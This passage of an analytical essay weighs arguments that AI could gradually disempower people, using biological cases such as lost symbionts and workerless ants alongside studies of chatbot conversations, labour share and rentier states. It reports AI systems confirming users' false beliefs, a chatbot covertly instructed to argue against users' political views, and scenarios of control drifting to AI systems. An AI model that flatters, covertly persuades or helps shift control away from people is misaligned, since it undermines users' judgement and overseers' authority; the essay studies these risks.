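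People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS and still chooses where to go. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement. By this standard, a claims handler who forgets the wording of a policy has lost little compared with one who can no longer tell whether a rejection is unfair.

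### Decisions that people hand over

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often such losses could be happening. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for three kinds of risk, and for signs in the conversations that the harm had occurred.

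| Risk | Example | Conversations with severe risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's belief that relatives are conspiring against them | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user sends messages that Claude wrote to a partner without changing them | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

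These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a chatbot would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

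Users often asked to be told what to say or who was right, and seldom pushed back on the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but not where they had come to believe something false, probably because they hadn't noticed. Companies that train models on such ratings could therefore reward answers that weaken people's judgement. In tests, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly favoured nor reliably penalised such answers.

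Between late 2024 and late 2025, the risks became more common in rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so it would miss a gradual loss of autonomy, such as a person handing over one more decision each month. It would also miss regret that users never mentioned to Claude. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings on a four-level scale more than 95 per cent of the time, which is good enough for rough rates but not precise ones.

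It is harder to measure how much ordinary work people hand over without checking it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so or how much was at stake. Anthropic published more direct evidence about programmers in February 2026. New users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, so less approval did not simply mean less control. Agents have become more capable since then, and people may now leave more to them.

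Even where people stay involved, their work may reflect less of what they want, and counting the people still employed would not reveal this. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams work faster but their human members mostly pass on what the AI suggests, competition will favour work that no longer reflects anyone's values very closely.

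### Changing people's minds without their noticing

AI could also use persuasion to influence decisions that people still make themselves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems' main advantage was how quickly they supplied information. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

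People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use. Registered voters in three American states used a chatbot the researchers had built for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for another eight weeks.

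For one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was instructed to. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale that combined three questions, covert persuasion did have a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

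The chatbot had few chances to present its arguments about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to bring it up more often. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. A covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often and were no more persuaded.

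Timing may explain part of the gap. People gave their views right after the open conversation, but they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was almost three times as large as in the whole group, though still less than a third of the open effect. The 21 points might therefore shrink if researchers measured them a month later.

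Velez and colleagues kept the covert arguments mild and used only written instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might be more persuasive. But opinions about basic income are probably easier to change than opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate. The company would also risk discovery, since even with mild arguments, users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

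The experiment is fairly strong evidence that covert persuasion through a chatbot's instructions is a weak way to control people, at least over two months and on one issue. A chatbot that makes a decision for someone doesn't have to change their mind. But people rarely let a chatbot decide their vote. In the last week of September 2026, Americans asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of their conversations with Claude.

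### Who gains control first

A mitochondrion almost never regains a gene it has lost, whereas people can take back decisions they have delegated. Someone who lets a chatbot write her messages can write the next one herself, and a bank that has automated its lending can return the decisions to its staff if they still know how to assess loans.

The people who lose control often can't take it back themselves. Suppose a bank replaces the judgement of its 500 loan officers with an AI system, and a team of six people sets the system's limits. Humans still determine who gets a loan, but six of them do so instead of 500. Only the bank's managers can reverse the change, and they may have gained from it.

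Control over lending has so far passed from many people to a few. It would pass to the AI only if the six stopped setting the limits, for instance by letting the system adjust them according to which customers repaid. Chatbots can also give a few people more control, because a person who writes a chatbot's instructions can reach millions of users even if the chatbot has no aims of its own. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what people fear from the few companies that control widely used chatbots.

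People own or direct AI systems, but in the merger that produced mitochondria, nobody directed the nucleus, which evolved along with the rest of the cell. We can therefore use biology to suggest how control might drift from people to AI systems, but not how the people who own or direct those systems would use the control they gained along the way. They might resist handing it on to machines, since they would lose their own power, but they might also resist returning it to everyone else.

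The transfer of know-how to AI resembles gene transfer in some ways. In both, a central copy replaces many local ones, partly because it takes fewer resources, and those who held the local copies come to depend on what the centre supplies. The two differ in whether the loss can be reversed and in who controls the centre. People, unlike mitochondria, can also refuse to work until they get a say in how the system runs, but this gives them influence only while the system depends on their work.

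## Components that stop being needed

An evolutionary transition usually leaves components with little power but a secure place. Most human cells would die without their mitochondria, for example, so selection favours cells that maintain them. The fear about AI is nearly the opposite, that people might keep their families, homes and legal rights but firms and governments could manage without them.

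Some components have lost their place this way. They are less famous than the mitochondrion or the honeybee worker, but they are a better guide to what can happen once something else can do a component's job.

### Replaced and discarded components

Cicadas, like other sap-feeding insects, depend on bacteria for nutrients, and many species carry two kinds. *Sulcia* makes most of the essential amino acids, while *Hodgkinia* makes two others, along with two vitamins. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) examined 24 Japanese species and found *Sulcia* in all of them but *Hodgkinia* in only nine. The other 15 carried yeast-like fungi instead.

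The closest relatives of these fungi are parasites of cicadas. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced the genome of one fungus and found that it could probably make almost all amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to replace what *Hodgkinia* made. They estimate that cicadas lost *Hodgkinia* at least three times. The bacterium may have been failing before it was lost, since in some cicadas its genome has broken into dozens of small circles with only a few genes on each. It lives only in cicadas, so each time a cicada lineage lost it, that branch of the bacterium died out.

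The newcomers can be replaced too. Most no longer grow outside a cicada, and *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* notes that other fungi have since displaced some of them. Similar replacements have happened in other sap-feeding insects. *Unity Makes Strength* reports that yeasts have replaced the usual bacterium in some aphids.

The fungus seems able to do most of *Sulcia*'s job too, so it is harder to explain why every cicada in the sample had kept *Sulcia*. One possible reason is that *Sulcia* still works well. Its genome has much the same genes in much the same order in all the cicadas the researchers sequenced. A capable substitute may therefore not be enough to displace a component that works reliably.

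Mitochondria are much harder to lose, but one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, has lost them. It lives in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen. Many microbes in such places have only shrunken mitochondria, which supply little or no energy but build clusters of iron and sulphur that essential proteins need. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains how *Monocercomonoides* can live without even these. Its ancestors picked up genes for a different set of cluster-building enzymes, of a type found in bacteria, that work outside mitochondria. The researchers searched its genome for mitochondrial proteins and found none, although they found the genes for other standard parts of a eukaryotic cell using the same methods.

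The organism seems to have acquired the substitute enzymes before it lost its mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers this from the organism's closest relative, which has these enzymes but still has a reduced mitochondrion.

When Karnkowska and Hampl wrote, this was the only known eukaryote that had lost its mitochondria completely. Such losses are rare because a cell must first replace, or stop needing, every essential thing the mitochondrion does, so a single remaining function can be enough to preserve a component. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has kept a remnant that supplies no energy and probably builds no iron-sulphur clusters, apparently because the remnant makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts.

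Some ant species have lost their workers. *A parasitic, parthenogenetic ant with only queens and without workers or males* (Hamaguchi, Kinomura and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the Japanese species *Temnothorax kinomurai*. A young queen invades the nest of a related species and stings the host queen and some of the workers to death. The surviving workers raise her offspring, all of which are queens. Of 43 young queens that the researchers gave a chance to take over host workers, only seven survived to reproduce.

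The ancestors of *T. kinomurai* were probably slave-making ants, whose own workers raided other nests for pupae. In slave-making species, the workers that emerge from stolen pupae do the housekeeping, so the species' own workers have little to do except raid. *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding* (Heinze, Buschinger and colleagues, 2015) found that another group of slave-makers lost its own workers at least three times.

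A lineage can also start to lose its workers suddenly. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes mutant clonal raider ants that grew into small, queen-like insects instead of workers. The change probably took a single genetic step. The mutants laid about twice as many eggs as ordinary ants and foraged less. All of them survived to adulthood when they made up a tenth or less of a colony's pupae, but only about half did when they made up more than half.

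Trible and colleagues count more than a dozen losses of the worker caste among ants, all of them in parasites that came to depend on another species' workers. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* reports that three such parasites of leaf-cutting ants have also lost many genes, especially for the sense of smell, much as bacteria living inside cells do.

| Component | Its job | What took over | What became of it |
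|---|---|---|---|
| *Hodgkinia* in 15 Japanese cicadas | Making two amino acids and two vitamins | Fungi descended from parasites | Died out in those cicadas |
| The mitochondrion of *Monocercomonoides* | Building iron–sulphur clusters | Enzymes of a bacterial type, elsewhere in the cell | Disappeared |
| Workers of *Temnothorax kinomurai* | Raising young and finding food | Workers of another species | No longer develop, though queens carry on the lineage |

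In all three cases, the whole still needed the work but no longer needed the component that used to do it. The same could happen to people if AI did their work at lower cost. But they would be better placed than *Hodgkinia*, because a person who loses a job doesn't die of it and may still have savings and a vote. People also work, pay taxes, buy goods, and serve as soldiers and officials, so replacing them in one role would not make them dispensable in the others.

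### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in all these roles. They describe an institution as aligned if it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, which is explicit alignment, and they depend on human labour and thought, which is implicit alignment.
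3. If they came to depend less on people, both kinds of alignment would weaken, and institutions could drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all three drifted far enough, people would be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

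Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

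| | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit alignment | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy | Education, criticism, moderation of content | Elections, public consultation |
| Implicit alignment | Workers earn most of the income and spend it | Ideas need living people to spread them | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |
| Relative disempowerment | People get richer but make few of the decisions | Human art thrives at the edge of a culture made mostly by AI | Elections continue, but AI systems do most of the governing |
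| Absolute disempowerment | People can't afford land, energy or food | AI systems produce culture for each other and use people as a resource | People live under laws they can neither understand nor change |

In this account, competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI. Companies can copy an AI system but have to train each new employee, and they pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to software. People may also stop learning a trade because they expect AI to take it over, which gives firms another reason to automate. Wages could be a misleading sign of what is coming. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise for some time and then collapse before AI can do every task.

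Their argument about culture compares harmful ideologies to parasites. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, just as a parasite dies out if it kills every host. If AI systems could keep an ideology going, that limit would disappear. As an early sign, they point to "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, which could then imitate it with little prompting. The episode did little harm, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent such imitation, so it is only slight evidence that harmful ideas could thrive without human followers.

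Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to correct each other. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the problem would move to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on their taxes. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax and influence public opinion. All this could happen with each firm, official and customer just doing what seemed advantageous at the time.

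The argument depends most on its second claim. If institutions serve people mainly because they need their work, replacing people is dangerous even when the AI does exactly as its owners ask. Replacing them matters less if the main reasons are laws, elections and moral beliefs.

### What the labour share shows

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of national income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that the share for the whole year was on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

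This does not mean that labour has lost ten percentage points. The 60 per cent figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the lower figure leaves out. In 2019 the two measures already differed by roughly 6 points. (GDP and gross domestic income measure the same total, one through spending and the other through earnings, so that difference matters little.)

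Most of the fall in labour's share of income happened before modern AI. Employee compensation fell from about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970 to about 52 per cent in the early 2010s. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, production moving abroad and weaker unions. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) emphasised the growth of very profitable companies that spend a small part of their revenue on wages. AI may have lowered the share further without replacing anyone, because spending on data centres has brought chip-makers very large profits.

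The latest figure therefore fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The long decline also suggests that American institutions have coped with some of the change Kulveit and colleagues worry about, and that labour's share was less stable than they assumed.

Workers can also become better off while their share of income falls. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 while labour's share drops from 50 to 25 per cent. Total pay rises from 50 to 75, so workers can buy 50 per cent more, but they now direct a quarter of the economy's spending power instead of half. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and other capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Those figures would be a much more direct test of their argument than the labour share is.

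### When firms replace people gradually or suddenly

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model of when firms would replace people. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they present the results as scenarios, not forecasts. The model separates competence, which is how well a worker does the tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers combine their efforts. In a firm of *m* workers, output per worker is

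*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

where *L* is the firm's competence and *y* its average level of coordination. The middle term stands for the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term stands for the growing cost of coordination. Output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1 workers. That is 6 workers when *y* is 0.75, the value for most people in the model, and about 43 when *y* is 0.96. Once *y* reaches 1, there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

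Competence depends heavily on a firm's weakest skill. Working alone, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both is more competent than any single person in the model but less competent than the mixed firm.

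Now suppose that a person could earn 1 elsewhere and that running one copy of the AI also costs 1. A balanced team of six people produces 13.8 units per person. If the AI's coordination is 0.80, its firms produce at most 12.2 units per copy, and all twelve specialists in the model have jobs. When coordination rises to just over 0.85, AI firms reach 13.8 units per copy and undercut the human teams. Human-only firms then disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

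Replacement is gradual when people and AI work in the same firm. In the second example, the AI coordinates well from the start, at 0.96, and its skills rise from 3 to 3.4. The number of specialists a mixed firm needs falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) and reaches zero when the AI's skills are at about 3.3.

In the sudden case, counting jobs alone would give no warning. Job counts can also miss large falls in earnings. In a version of the model where people could earn only 0.25 elsewhere, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 when AI that merely matches the average person arrives, but everyone stays in work.

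The model also counts against the fear that everyone will lose their jobs once AI surpasses people at every task. In a small market, specialists keep theirs because hiring them can still be worth the cost if they accept low enough pay. That result holds only around the point where AI first overtakes people, and Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to jobs if AI keeps improving. Low-paid work would also give people little economic influence.

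Imas and colleagues think today's AI agents still coordinate poorly, which would explain why they see no big effect on employment yet. The numbers in their examples are invented, so we can't use the model to judge which path is more likely. The model also leaves out strikes, laws and elections.

A firm without employees can still sell to people whom other firms pay, somewhat as a workerless ant relies on another species' workers. But not every firm can do this at once. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and if most firms stopped paying wages, consumers would have to get their money from dividends or the government. Otherwise firms would have to sell mainly to each other and to AI systems, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

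### States that can live without taxing workers

Political scientists call a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, extend the comparison to governments that would live on taxes from AI. They cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

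(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP when labour earns 60 per cent of income, 26 per cent when it earns 30 per cent, and under 10 per cent when it earns 10 per cent. In the last case, a government would have to find most of its revenue elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens receive free schooling and health care. Saudis do lack political influence, since they have no national elections. Their disempowerment is closer to relative than to absolute.

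Researchers disagree about whether oil causes such regimes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. But oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, were autocratic before drilling began.

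Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing countries with their own past, using much longer historical records. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and that in many tests they became slightly more democratic.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. This timing fits the theory, because a government can't live on oil money it doesn't receive. However, a pattern is easier to find when researchers can choose where to divide the period.

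Oil seems more likely to help autocrats stay in power than to bring down established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. This is mildly reassuring for democracies that come to depend on AI revenue, but worrying for people who don't yet have a vote.

There is also experimental evidence that taxation makes citizens more demanding. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo that began collecting property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government. This supports one link in the argument, but it doesn't show whether the government treated them better.

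The Gulf states show that being needed is not always enough to protect people. Citizens make up about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and migrants do most of the work. The economy would stop without migrants, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour it needs much less. Employers can replace any one migrant, and the law makes it hard for migrants to strike. Being needed as a group gives people influence only if they can act as a group, so implicit alignment is weaker on its own than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

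### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička argues that such scenarios portray people as unrealistically passive. In his reading, all the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe make the danger worse, whereas he expects some feedback loops to reduce it. People who see their jobs or freedoms at risk may strike, form movements and vote for restrictions, and a warning can prevent the predicted harm if enough people believe it. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity", and thinks it could happen before AI reaches the level people fear.

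His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better because many are highly skilled. He also expects conflict between groups of people, since those who make their living from AI would defend it. Countries would respond differently, so a uniform, worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely.

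The examples show that people resist and when their resistance works. The Luddites lost after the British government sent in thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. American screenwriters, whom Jedlička also mentions, struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, largely because the studios still needed them to write scripts.

This points to the best reply to Jedlička, which is that people need influence to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect it to weaken as AI does more of the work of police and soldiers. They also expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that don't.

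A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Let *x* be people's influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the spread of AI removes a fixed amount *a* each year, while resistance restores *rx*(1 − *x*). Resistance is weak when people have lost little, because few are angry, and weak again when they have lost nearly everything, because few can do anything about it. The yearly change is

*rx*(1 − *x*) − *a*

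If *r* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.04, influence starts near 1 and falls, but settles at about 0.72, as Jedlička would expect. If a crisis then pushes it below 0.28, resistance can no longer keep up and influence falls to zero. If AI spreads faster, so that *a* exceeds 0.05, influence falls to zero from any starting point.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but under the model, the two sides would have to settle how fast AI makes people dispensable compared with how fast people organise. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the next few years, while employers and governments still need people, and weaker for a later period when they might not. He accepts that governments could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

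### Property and votes without economic leverage

Unlike cells, people can own property and vote, so they could keep some influence after their labour lost its value. Someone who owned shares in AI companies would gain from automation even if she lost her job to it.

Ownership protects people less well if others reinvest more. Suppose ordinary households own half of all capital and spend most of the returns, so their holdings grow by 2 per cent a year. The other owners reinvest nearly all of their returns, and their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year. After 30 years the households are 81 per cent richer, but their share of all capital has fallen from 50 per cent to about 9, even though nobody has taken anything from them. If competition from data centres had meanwhile tripled the price of land and energy, the households could also afford less of both than before.

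At present, the other owners would be a small number of rich people. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might come to in effect own themselves, and that people with no economic role might be too weak to defend their property rights.

Payments from the state depend even more on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. But Alaskans could still vote, and in 2022 the legislature approved payments of more than $3,000 each.

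Retired people are the best evidence that people who don't work can still protect their interests by voting. Many live on public pensions, which politicians in democracies are notoriously reluctant to cut. But retired people also have allies among workers, who pay for the pensions and expect to receive them one day. If nearly everyone lived on public money, voters would have no such allies, and the money would come from AI companies, which could lobby against paying it.

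The record of rich democracies is also encouraging. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. But all those countries still needed their citizens' work, so the finding doesn't show whether wealth alone would protect elections.

Formal power can last long after its economic basis has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. The House of Lords could still veto most laws until 1911, 140 years after Richard Arkwright founded his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. But the lords also owned much of the country's land and supplied many of its ministers and army officers, whereas most people have only one vote each and would have to vote together.

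## Associations that stopped short of fusion, and what they suggest about safeguards

Most organisms that cooperate never fuse. Peas and beans house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen in their roots, and after tens of millions of years both partners can still live apart. Such partnerships are more useful cases than the mitochondrion for anyone who wants to use AI heavily and still be able to refuse it, because biologists can study what has kept the partners separate.

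### Between independence and fusion

Wilmsen and Kost distinguish between a working body and a lineage that evolves, and they use this distinction to define six types. Types I to III are single units that have only a body, only a lineage, or both. The other three are partnerships.

| Type | Do the partners function as one body? | Do they reproduce as one lineage? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | No | No | The Hawaiian bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria |
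| V | Yes | No | The crawling "slug" that slime mold cells form when food runs out |
| VI | Yes | Yes | Aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria they inherit; a honeybee colony |

How much partners depend on each other can change with their surroundings. Some bacteria that can't make a certain nutrient form clusters with others that supply it, and may separate again when the nutrient becomes plentiful around them. Dependence can also vary within a single pair of species. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) compared different pairings of *Paramecium* with its algae and found that the partners could live apart in some pairings but needed each other in others.

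Wilmsen and Kost found no partners that reproduce as one lineage but still live as separate bodies. They suggest that partners may always come to function as one body before they reproduce as one lineage. Most people's use of AI resembles type IV, since they could manage without it. A company that can't operate without AI but can still change suppliers is closer to type V.

### What predicts fusion

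The best predictor of whether groups of cells become permanently multicellular is how the groups form. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species from 17 lineages that had become multicellular separately. In 12 of the lineages, daughter cells stay together after division, so each group is made of clones. Nine of these 12 have become permanently multicellular, meaning they have produced species that can complete their life cycle only as multicellular organisms. In the other five lineages, separate cells gather into groups, and none has produced such a species. If nine of the 17 lineages had become permanently multicellular at random, the chance of all nine being clonal would have been less than 1 per cent.

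Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types as species whose cells gather, and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Yet relatedness among cells that gather can be as high as 0.98. Fisher and colleagues think even a small departure from clonality can matter, because a cell may at some point do better by reproducing alone. Selection then preserves its ability to do so, which can stall the transition. Roberta Fisher gave another reason in an interview with the University of Oxford: some species benefit from being multicellular for only part of their life cycle.

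In insects, the corresponding predictor is monogamy. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, used data on 267 species of ants, bees and wasps to reconstruct how their ancestors mated. In all eight eusocial lineages studied, females had originally mated with a single male. According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, the biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. His criticism is fair, because the strength of the result depends on how common monogamy is among solitary species. If 80 per cent of them were monogamous, all eight lineages would be monogamous by chance 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent if only half were.

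Theorists have also questioned whether monogamy favours sterile workers. In a model by Jason Olejarz and colleagues, mutations for sterility sometimes spread only when queens mated twice. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced this result largely to the assumption that a mutation makes workers either completely sterile or not sterile at all. When they allowed mutations to have partial effects, monogamy always made it easier for altruistic sterility to begin evolving.

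Hughes and colleagues also found that queens mate with many males only in lineages whose workers can no longer become breeders. This result, which Wilson's criticism doesn't affect, suggests that workers remained committed to helping even after their colonies had lost the close kinship that first favoured it. Removing the original cause of a dependence may therefore not end the dependence, which is a reason to put safeguards in place early.

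Between partners of different species, inheritance predicts dependence well. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, collected experiments on 106 partnerships that removed a host's beneficial bacteria and measured its fitness in different ways, such as growth, survival or number of offspring. Hosts that inherited their bacteria from a parent lost 52 per cent of their fitness on average, compared with 21 per cent for hosts that acquired them anew. Removing inherited bacteria that supplied nutrients reduced fitness by 61 per cent, about three times as much as removing inherited bacteria that provided defence. A host needs nutrients all the time but needs defence only when enemies are around.

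In the 54 partnerships whose age was known, hosts were not clearly more dependent on older partners, so dependence doesn't simply build up with time. These are correlations, and there are exceptions in both directions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from the sea in each generation but can't live without them. Some aphids inherit a defensive bacterium but can lose it without noticeable harm.

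### How separate partners keep leverage

Legumes, the plant family that includes peas and beans, acquire their root bacteria from the soil. The bacteria live in small swellings called nodules, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Supplying nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that supplied none could save that energy and still benefit from the nitrogen the others supply.

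Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalise rhizobia that fail to supply nitrogen. They replaced the air around normally cooperative bacteria with argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had no nitrogen to fix. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as bacteria of the same strain in normal air. The result was similar whether the researchers treated whole plants, half of a root system or a single nodule. The smaller-scale tests are more convincing, because a whole plant deprived of nitrogen might have had less food to give its bacteria.

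Biologists have been less certain that legumes in general penalise poor partners. A 2020 review, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, points out that plants may instead form more nodules with the strains they prefer. A plant can keep leverage over a partner by choosing it at the start or by penalising it later, and may do both.

Newer experiments with peas support the idea that plants penalise poor partners, and show that whether a plant penalises a mediocre partner depends on whether it also has a better one. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave each plant two of three strains, which supplied nitrogen at the full rate, at about 30 per cent of it, or not at all. Nodules with the intermediate strain contained far fewer nitrogen-supplying cells when the plant also had the best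 strain than when it had the one that supplied no nitrogen.

When a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the peas could not penalise them separately and treated both as poor partners. A host's leverage is therefore limited by how well it can tell which partner did the work.

Leverage can also harm a partner that has not cheated. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) reports that when researchers gave a relative of alfalfa plenty of nitrogen fertiliser, its nodules changed in ways that resembled its response to bacteria that supplied nothing, even though the bacteria inside them were able to cooperate.

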